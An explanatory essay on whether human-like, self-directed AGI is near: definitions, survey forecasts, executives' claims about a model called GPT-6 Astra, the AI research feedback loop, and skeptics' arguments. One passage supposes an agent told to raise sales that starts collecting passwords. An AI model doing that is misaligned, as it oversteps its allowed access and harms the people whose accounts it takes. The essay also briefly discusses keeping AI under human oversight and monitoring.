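# Is self-directed, human-like artificial general intelligence near, and do researchers and the public want it?

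## What "general", "human-like" and "self-directed" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, whereas most earlier AI did one thing well. Definitions differ, and many people who use the term also mean a machine that thinks as a person does, or one that decides for itself what to pursue. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that several AI companies say they intend to build AGI. People disagree about whether these companies are close, and about whether AI researchers and the public want them to succeed. Evidence on the second question is either stated preference (what people say they want) or revealed preference (what can be inferred from their work, money and use of AI).

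The term "artificial general intelligence" predates AI companies' interest in it. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technologies to describe systems that would rival the brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. In 2001, Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase for a book Ben Goertzel was planning. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored. Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out in 2007 and described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could also learn to solve problems their builders had not foreseen.

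The few people who took up the phrase "artificial general intelligence" were out of favour. AI research had slumped in the 1990s, and Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". By 2018 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, was using the phrase in its charter to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defined AGI by the market value of the machine's work, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin had described a kind of mind.

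The meaning of AGI has kept changing since. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. When executives of Nvidia and OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Astra AGI in September 2026, neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

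### Three properties that come apart

Generality means breadth, and Musser uses two examples to show that breadth is independent of level of skill. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but does only arithmetic, which makes it a narrow system, one that is competent in a single domain or a few related ones. The first large language models would attempt an answer on almost any subject, but much of what they wrote was poor.

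Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, built a grid on the same idea. One axis separates narrow from general systems. The other runs from software without any AI up through five levels of performance: emerging (about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better), competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th), exceptional (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, as superhuman but narrow. A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was only "Emerging AGI". It wrote short essays and simple code competently, but its mathematics and factual accuracy fell short.

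The boundary between narrow and general is less settled than the grid suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps, by the number and variety of tasks a system masters. They also object to the two-way split, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria. Morris and colleagues decline to fix the share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people fail at plenty of things and still count as generally intelligent. Two observers can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the system is general.

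"Human-like" can mean that a machine matches what people achieve or that it works the way people work. Gubrud's comparison with the brain mixed the two. Morris and colleagues argue for counting only achievements, so a system need not think or understand in a human way, or feel anything, to qualify. Burnell and colleagues agree, but make the human comparison much more detailed. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then seeing where the machine falls among those adults on each faculty. A high average would not be enough, because a machine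 with a serious weakness in one faculty would probably fail at some work that most people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) scores systems on a similar list.

A language model that matches human results on a test still works differently from a person. Musser writes that brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess, whereas language models show no clear separation between language processing and reasoning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told him that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet.

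Self-direction means forming, keeping and revising one's own goals, not just choosing steps toward goals set by others. A dog is not generally intelligent in the human sense, but it looks for food, avoids what frightens it and loses interest in a ball without anyone assigning it these aims. How far it can revise them is doubtful. On one philosophical view of agency that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe, the dog simply eats when it is hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress, dislike the answer and adopt a rule about dinner. Self-direction, like generality, therefore comes in degrees, and a creature with modest abilities can have a good deal of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account of AI agents does not require human-like beliefs and desires. A robot may cross a room and pursue complicated ends there without representing the room as a person would. On this account, researchers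 can look for self-direction in a machine's behaviour without first settling whether it has a mind.

### How a current system is made

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, billions of them in the larger models. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training procedure penalises it more the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this throughout the text.

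Defenders of next-word prediction argue that, although the task sounds narrow, doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, since the next word in a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas goes further and calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

A second stage uses reinforcement learning. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's explanation, the learner repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely, so over time the learner's behaviour tends to maximise its expected total reward. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In a related method from 2022,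 Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it further on the successful attempts. AI companies now also use AI models to supply the reward, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how much of their research these companies pass to machines.

Both stages yield an optimising system, meaning one shaped to score highly on an objective that someone else specified. The model's numbers then normally stay fixed while people use it. It can use new information in the text it is given, or in notes that other software stores for it, but using the model does not change the network. It therefore lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after training without a new training run.

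A model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, acting and using the result to choose its next action until a task ends. Suppose a company asks an agent why its website is slow. The model writes a command that measures loading times, and ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The output shows that the images are very large, so the model writes a command to compress them, which the software also runs. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches a limit. What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and surroundings, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the same model may need very different oversight in different settings. Burnell and colleagues would therefore test the model together with its tools and software, though they admit that a model then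 seems more intelligent when the software around it is better.

The loop can run for a long time, but it has to start somewhere. In the example, the company wrote the goal.

### Three grades of autonomy

An agent that works unsupervised for hours looks self-directed, and in ordinary speech people call it autonomous. That word can refer to three different abilities.

At the lowest grade of self-direction, an agent carries out a goal it is given, such as compressing a folder of images. At the next grade, it chooses its own sub-goals. Told to make a website faster, it decides to measure first, then deal with the images, then rewrite a slow database query, and it drops a plan that fails. Both grades are delegated autonomy, in which the agent pursues someone else's goal with little supervision. At the highest grade, the agent would originate its own goals. It would take up a project no one had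 asked for, and persist with it or abandon it for reasons that do not trace back to an instruction.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of "goal complexity" covers the same range in finer steps. It runs from a single goal pursued directly, through goals that the agent must break into parts, to balancing and sequencing many sub-goals. At the top, an agent "can also generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". They also put interpreting vague objectives at this level, which blurs the distinction between working out someone else's goal and generating one's own. An assistant told to "sort out the Leeds contract" has to work out what the boss wants, but the aim is still the boss's.

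An agent that is following orders can look self-directed if it adopts a surprising sub-goal. For example, an agent told to raise sales might start collecting passwords, and an observer could conclude that it has goals of its own. But collecting passwords may just be a bad way to pursue the assigned goal. Better evidence of self-direction would be a goal that persists after the order ends or conflicts with it.

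Most scales of autonomy measure how little humans supervise AI systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, runs from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. They consider the highest level undesirable unless developers have tightly contained the system and limited and aligned its capabilities. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses a scale from AL0, no AI involvement in research work, to AL5, full autonomy. It cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that over 90 per cent of the work there is at AL3, "AI collaborates", or higher. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length here is the time a skilled human would need. All of these measures can rise a long way while people still set every goal.

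### The definitions behind forecasts and claims

The date a survey reports for human-level AI applies to the particular definition the survey used. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, has used two definitions since its first survey paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) told respondents, for both definitions, to ignore jobs where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

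Both wordings can be misread. Researchers give dates more than sixty years apart for the two, although every occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read adoption into the second question despite the instruction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the question expressly excludes. They also define HLMI using the wording of a different survey. In that survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

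More recent forecasts use other thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), compares machines with strong professionals and adds a limit on cost. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asks about a "weakly general" system and the "first general" one. Its criteria must be checkable, and Sarma and colleagues judge that they set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI.

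| Term | What the machine must do | Must it set its own goals? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, in the surveys of Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour, in the same surveys | Every occupation, on the same terms | No |
| AGI, for the Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks; be on sale; cost at most five times the equivalent human labour | No |
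| Metaculus's "weakly general" and "first general" systems | Pass fixed, checkable tests of capability | No |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as a "highly autonomous" system | Not stated; delegated autonomy would satisfy the words |
| "Competent AGI", for Morris and colleagues | Reach at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, with the ability to learn new skills | No; autonomy has a separate scale |

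OpenAI's is the only entry that includes autonomy in the definition, but a company's research department could be highly autonomous in that sense while working on whatever the board had chosen. Morris and colleagues discuss autonomy at more length, with six levels that describe how people and a machine share the work. The human does everything at the lowest level, then uses AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and, at the top, an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, interprets this scale as a measure of interaction between people and systems, not as a condition for being AGI. Designers could build an AGI and decide to run it as a consultant. Even the example for the top level is a personal assistant that is supposed to know when to consult a human.

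Some definitions of AGI require self-direction. Goertzel and Pennachin's phrase "autonomous self-control" suggests this, and Sarma and colleagues list "autonomous goal-pursuit", the ability to formulate complex goals as well as pursue them, as a separate family of definitions. They then set it aside in favour of task performance, which is easier to measure, and note that a system could count as AGI by its economic usefulness without this ability.

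A forecast that HLMI will arrive within twenty years does not cover whether it will have aims of its own. HLMI and full automation of labour arguably include the ability to choose aims, since a machine that can do every occupation can do the work of a novelist or of a scientist who chooses her own problems. But this shows only that the machine could propose good aims when someone wanted them. Whether it would have its own aims and act on them unasked depends on what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies propensities and leave them outside their ten faculties, as something that needs separate evaluation. Grace and colleagues also put traits such as taking actions to attain power in a separate question from the one about HLMI.

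## The view that general AI is near or already here

Some people think that AGI already exists and that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Others, including the heads of several AI companies, expect it within about three years and can list what today's systems still lack.

### The case that it has already arrived

Earlier AI programs could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, and a program trained on several tasks could do only those tasks. Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models do not have this limit. A user can describe any task in the prompt, including one that was not in the training data, with a few worked examples or none, and the model will attempt it. Researchers call this in-context learning. One example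 in the paper asks for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as opposites with the same number of letters.

The essay lists five kinds of breadth: topics, tasks, languages, modalities (text, images, sound and, in principle, a robot's sensors) and the ability to take instructions. It compares the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its operators could program it for any calculation. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but they were no more general.

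Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also divide the objections into two kinds. A prescriptive objection holds that a system must work in a certain way to count as intelligent, for example by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. An empirical objection holds that a system built differently will fail at something. They reject prescriptive objections outright because they think a good test should be enough to judge whether a system is intelligent. They invite critics with empirical objections to propose a test, but expect newer models to pass it before long.

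This argument gives good support for the models' breadth but much less for their level of skill. The essay concedes that the models of the day invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but replies that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. Yet a system could fix these flaws and still be far from superintelligent, since a legal assistant who never invents a case is merely competent. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of the same year only "Emerging". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, answered the essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), where he recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had apparently once expected a single summer's work to solve computer vision.

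By early 2026 the models were far better, and four researchers at the University of California San Diego made the case again in a comment in the journal *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then dropped requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every subject, as Erika Johnson explained for their university.

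They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a human by text alone. In March 2025 another group at the same university found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and his co-authors claim only the first two tiers for current models, and argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

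Much of the comment deals with standard objections. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Critics also complain that models need far more data than a child. The authors answer that a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took one year.

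Philosophers who discussed the comment on the news site Daily Nous, under the title *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, found several of these replies too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by human tasks, then dismisses the tasks that involve movement as an "anthropocentric bias". Elisa Freschi thought the chess comparison missed the point, because such a large gap in data suggests that the child and the model learn in different ways. The gap also matters in practice. A chess master has already learned to play, but most jobs keep requiring people to learn new things, and an employee who needed thousands of examples of each would soon lose the job.

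Tim Maudlin raises a more basic objection. In principle, a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. We infer intelligence from a person's good answers partly because we know that other people produce answers in roughly the way we do, and we do not know this about a machine. This argument has force against the claim that language models have minds like ours, but little against a forecast of AGI defined as matching human achievement, because a machine could do all the work people do by unintelligent means.

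The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different objection, that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two terms can set different standards. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", and one person can have general intelligence while being hopeless at most occupations. A machine that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks has to do far more. So someone can accept Chen's conclusion and still think the machine that employers and forecasters have in mind is years away.

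### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. When asked about AGI at the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there", as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. There he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He recalled that when OpenAI was founded, he and his colleagues expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

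OpenAI itself did not make the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though Information Age reported that he also thought it was "sort of" here, or close.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips trained Astra, was less guarded. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on 6 September. He had announced this twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In one of those announcements, in March, he gave a criterion, the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention it, and no one has shown that Astra can meet it. Marcus called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's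 *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Neither executive tied his claim to a test, so no result could confirm or refute it. Their claims are the opinions of two well-informed people with a great deal of money at stake. Ben Goertzel, who also wants AGI built, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

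### The case for a few years from now

Most company leaders place AGI in the near future, and several have given dates.

| Speaker | When | What is to arrive | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" | Within two years |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AGI | In five to ten years |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | February 2026 | Superintelligence | As early as 2028 |
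| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | 2029 or 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Reported in May 2026 | AI better than humans at almost everything | Not much beyond 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | In two to three years |

In May 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV collected the statements by Musk, Altman and Amodei, along with an estimate Hassabis made that month. Musk's two-year prediction runs out in 2026, and even the executives who now say that AGI is here claim less than he predicted. The dates also refer to different things. Altman predicts superintelligence, a much higher bar than Hassabis's AGI, yet his date is no later. OpenAI's automated researcher is a lower bar in one respect, because it would do only one kind of work, and it could arrive before any system that matches people at all kinds of work.

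Hassabis's estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved the most. In December 2025 he expected it between about 2030 and 2035. Ten months later he expected it between 2028 and 2029, an earlier and much narrower range. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, the change was partly due to the progress of AI agents, which he regards as a practice run for AGI.

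In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis named four problems that he thinks researchers must solve to reach AGI. Today's models lack continual learning. They also need better memory, because assistants lose track of information over long tasks, better reasoning, because a system that solves hard mathematical problems can still make an elementary logical mistake, and more consistent behaviour. His date for AGI is therefore a prediction that researchers will solve all four problems by about 2029. A separate estimate for each problem would be easier to check than his single date.

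### Four premises

Behind the various dates is an argument with four premises:

1. Measured abilities have risen steadily for years.
2. The inputs, chiefly computing power and money, keep growing.
3. AI does an increasing part of the research that improves AI.
4. No known barrier stands between present methods and AGI.

If all four are true, present trends should bring AI to human level fairly soon, and sooner still if the research itself speeds up.

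Models' test scores and the length of the tasks they can finish have both risen for several years. Some abilities once seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which would make progress hard to extrapolate. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that traces such jumps to how the tests were scored. If a test consists of five-digit sums and gives no credit for nearly correct answers, small models score zero while a somewhat larger one gets most of them right. With easier sums and partial credit, the same models improve gradually. This makes trend lines more trustworthy for abilities that tests cover, but not for untested ones.

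Growth in computing power and money is the easiest premise to confirm. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Roytburg reports that the largest data-centre companies now invest about 2 per cent of GDP a year. Growth in data is harder to confirm. Musk said at the start of 2025 that AI companies had already used up the stock of human writing, and Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI expert who doubted Hassabis's shorter timeline, told NDTV that machine-made text was diluting the original material. Reinforcement learning partly gets around this shortage because models can practise on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, but not all work can be checked this way.

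The argument depends mainly on the claim that there is no barrier, because more computing power leads to AGI only if it improves the missing abilities as it has improved the others. Brockman is confident that it will. In spring 2026 he told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". When the Stratechery interviewer suggested continual learning as a possible exception, he replied that the simple method of having an agent write notes in a scratchpad and read them later had gone "unreasonably far", and that whether memories end up in a file or in the network itself is a detail.

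Brockman and Hassabis therefore agree that AGI is close but disagree about whether one of the main obstacles exists. Notes clearly help an agent remember a customer's preferences or an earlier decision, but it is less clear that they can replace practice. A person who has driven for a year could not give a beginner the same skill by writing it down. If AGI needs that kind of learning and better notes cannot supply it, someone will have to discover another way, and trends in scores and spending cannot be used to predict when that would happen. The absence of known barriers is also weak evidence when researchers do not fully understand why their methods work, as Bergen said of language models in the article on his *Nature* comment.

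### The research feedback loop

General AI could still be near even if a necessary idea is missing, because machines that do AI research might find it. Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

In this loop, researchers have an idea, write the code to try it, run an experiment on expensive chips, and study the result. A model that writes the code faster lets them try more ideas in a month, so the next model arrives earlier or is better than it would have been. That model then speeds up the work a little more. Better models can also help design better chips, which provide more computing power for the next round.

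Each round of improvement is harder than the last, because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Suppose one improvement speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement *r* times as large, which brings another *r* times as large as that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink, and their total, including the first, is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first. If *r* is 0.5, for example, the total is twice the first improvement. The loop can sustain itself without additional money or staff only if *r* is at least 1.

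The parts of research that AI does not speed up hold *r* down. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and does not change the other half, the job takes 55 per cent of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Writing the code faster, for example, does not shorten an experiment that needs three weeks on a cluster of chips.

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is an example of what the loop can already do. Brockman told Stratechery that his engineers had about a month left before a deadline when one of the company's models produced some useful optimisations. Because they could verify that the design was correct, they let the model continue for the month without studying its changes. They later found that some of these were improvements on their own list that they would never have reached. The model supplied a lot of labour in a field where software can check the answer, but no such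 check exists for deciding which line of research is worth a year's computing budget.

AI also helps train new models. Siegler, a technology writer, reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark said Astra was the company's first release in which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training. Clark's statement does not measure how much the earlier models contributed.

Two assessments in September 2026 found it modest so far. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves (*r* below 1, in the terms above). Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (its report on its tests of the model), found no sustained doubling of its pace. Anthropic would have been well placed to notice a doubling, and it had commercial reasons to announce one. But a company that had become 50 per cent faster would also report no doubling,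 and a gain of that size, kept up for several years, would bring AGI noticeably closer.

OpenAI plans to strengthen this loop with an automated researcher by March 2028, but that target is not evidence that the loop is already strong. AI currently makes research faster but not self-sustaining, and the case for near-term AGI depends on present methods having no serious gap. If the loop became self-sustaining, a missing discovery would matter much less, and the early dates for AGI would be considerably easier to believe.

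### Commercial interest

After Huang's post, Marcus asked whether Nvidia's chief executive had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang plainly does. His congratulations to OpenAI came with a promise of 400,000 more graphics processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also need investors and customers to believe that their products will soon be worth far more.

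Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public prepare. That is a motive other than salesmanship, but it also means that he chose his emphasis for its effect. Calls to slow down are better evidence of sincerity, because a slower industry would presumably earn less, at least for a while. On the day of Huang's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, and Amodei's essay argued that the industry should control its pace. A cynic can answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and no one outside these companies can tell which motive is stronger.

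Academics with no such product to sell wrote the *Nature* comment, so commercial interest cannot be the only reason people hold this view. A speaker's commercial interest also does not make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to give little weight to unsupported statements such as Huang's and to examine the argument's premises, which outsiders can check.

Bond investors also have money at stake, but they profit from being right about growth, whether it is fast or slow. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that expectations of AGI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates. The growth of 10 per cent or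 more that some AI executives talk about would therefore put real rates near 10 per cent.

Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but they are still far below that level. He also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed investors. Fear could also explain the drop, since frightened investors buy Treasuries, which pushes yields down. Still, the level of rates is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief among investors that an economic transformation will begin within three years, though investors may be wrong.

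### Capability without aims

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that a machine could do most cognitive work, not that it would have its own goals.

Several people who hold this view accept this. Chen and his co-authors write that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically start only when a user sets them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility and safety but is not required for intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think a general system is harder to dismiss as a mere tool than a screwdriver is, since it can plan and prompt itself. Their main example, borrowed from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, is a system that turns $100,000 into $1 million by designing and selling a product online. The system's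 autonomy would be delegated, since it would choose its own suppliers and marketing but a person would have told it to make the money.

Brockman told Stratechery that human oversight and control were critical to maintain "forever", and he described the new model as carrying out what people want done. When the interviewer asked whether giving the models fewer rules would eventually make them uncontrollable, he pointed to better monitoring. His comments describe what OpenAI intends, but a company could train goals into a model unintentionally.

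An automated researcher would fit the same pattern, since its company would set its aim. Self-direction would follow only if systems trained to pursue long, complicated tasks come to have aims that outlast those tasks, and none of the arguments for early dates includes that premise.

Will Conner, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in response to new situations. If he is right, a generally intelligent system would be self-directed to some degree. The language models that Chen and his co-authors describe form no independent goals, so they would not be generally intelligent, and AGI in that sense would not have arrived.

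## The view that present methods will not reach it soon

People doubt that AGI is near for different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that larger language models alone would not bring machines to the human level. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported his remark alongside a survey in which more than three-quarters of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, mainly disputes how soon AGI will arrive. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and that AGI was about a decade away.

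Whether present methods can reach AGI is a separate question from whether AGI is near. If someone discovers a better method next year, LeCun could be right about language models and AGI could still arrive soon. If present methods work but need ten more years of improvement, Karpathy is right and LeCun is wrong.

Academics tend to be more sceptical than company leaders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that this may be because people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, the optimists at those companies are sincere, but agreement among them is weak evidence, as is agreement among the sceptics who stayed in universities.

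### Missing faculties

Karpathy complained that a user cannot tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember. A new employee makes fewer mistakes in her second month than in her first. She learns which client hates phone calls and which spreadsheet has errors, and she gets faster at routine work. An agent in the same job would start the second month with the same network it had in the first, a difference that continual learning would remove.

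Developers could in principle keep training the network on each day's work. But a network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so adjusting them for a new task tends to damage performance on old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old training data with the new reduces the damage, but then every update becomes a small version of the original training run. A company would also have to keep retesting a model that changed every day.

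Lasting memory is an easier requirement to meet, because remembering a fact is easier than acquiring a skill. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a job exceeds that limit, the software around the model has to drop or summarise the earlier part, and a summary may omit a detail that matters later. Engineers can gradually reduce this problem with larger limits and better notes.

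LeCun puts more weight on models of the physical world. Such a model would predict what would happen next if a system took a given action in its present situation, so the system could consider several actions before choosing one. A person makes this kind of prediction when she turns sideways to carry a tray through a narrow door. LeCun wants machines to learn this largely from video, by predicting a summary of the next scene, since no one could predict every detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Text gives little direct practice at this because it trains a model to continue descriptions of events, and writers leave out what readers already know, such as how a tray fits through a door.

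Marcus also thinks that language models lack proper models of the world, but he wants explicit ones, combined with rules for reasoning about them. In 2025 he pointed out that chatbots able to recite the rules of chess still made illegal moves. The usual reply is that predicting text well requires some internal picture of what the text describes, and that companies now train on images and video too. Both sides can accept that the models have a partial picture of the world, but they disagree about whether more training of the same kind will make it reliable.

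The last missing faculty is learning from little data. Bach described to Musser a system "much more compact than us" that would have read far less than people have, yet would learn and reason much better. In current training, by contrast, each example shifts the network's numbers only slightly, so a model must usually be trained on something many times before it learns it. In-context learning works from a few examples, but the network retains nothing from it after the conversation ends.

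A few examples can fit more than one rule. After 2, 4 and 8, the next number could be 16, if each number doubles, or 14, if the gap grows by two each time. A learner without more data needs some reason to prefer one rule. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that language can be learned from small amounts of data only if the learner considers a restricted range of hypotheses. It concludes that if language models ever manage this, it will be because they contain such restrictions. But this does not rule out present methods, since training on one large body of data might itself teach a model which hypotheses to prefer on the next task.

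It is also unclear how little data people need. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest language models get from text. If that is the right comparison, children are efficient with words but not with data in general, and machines may need more video, whereas if Bach is right, they need a better way of learning.

The best reply to this argument is that AI companies know about these gaps and are spending heavily to close them. Hassabis's list of unsolved problems overlaps with the sceptics' list, yet he expects AGI within two to three years. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long the work will take, and neither has a good method for estimating that. Continual learning is still missing in late 2026, which counts against the claim that AGI in a demanding sense has already arrived but does not support any particular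 later date.

### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks that most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can produce skill at almost any task by building the solution into the program, as chess programmers did, or by giving the program unlimited practice. Either method can produce a system that performs brilliantly at its task but cannot cope with anything new. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

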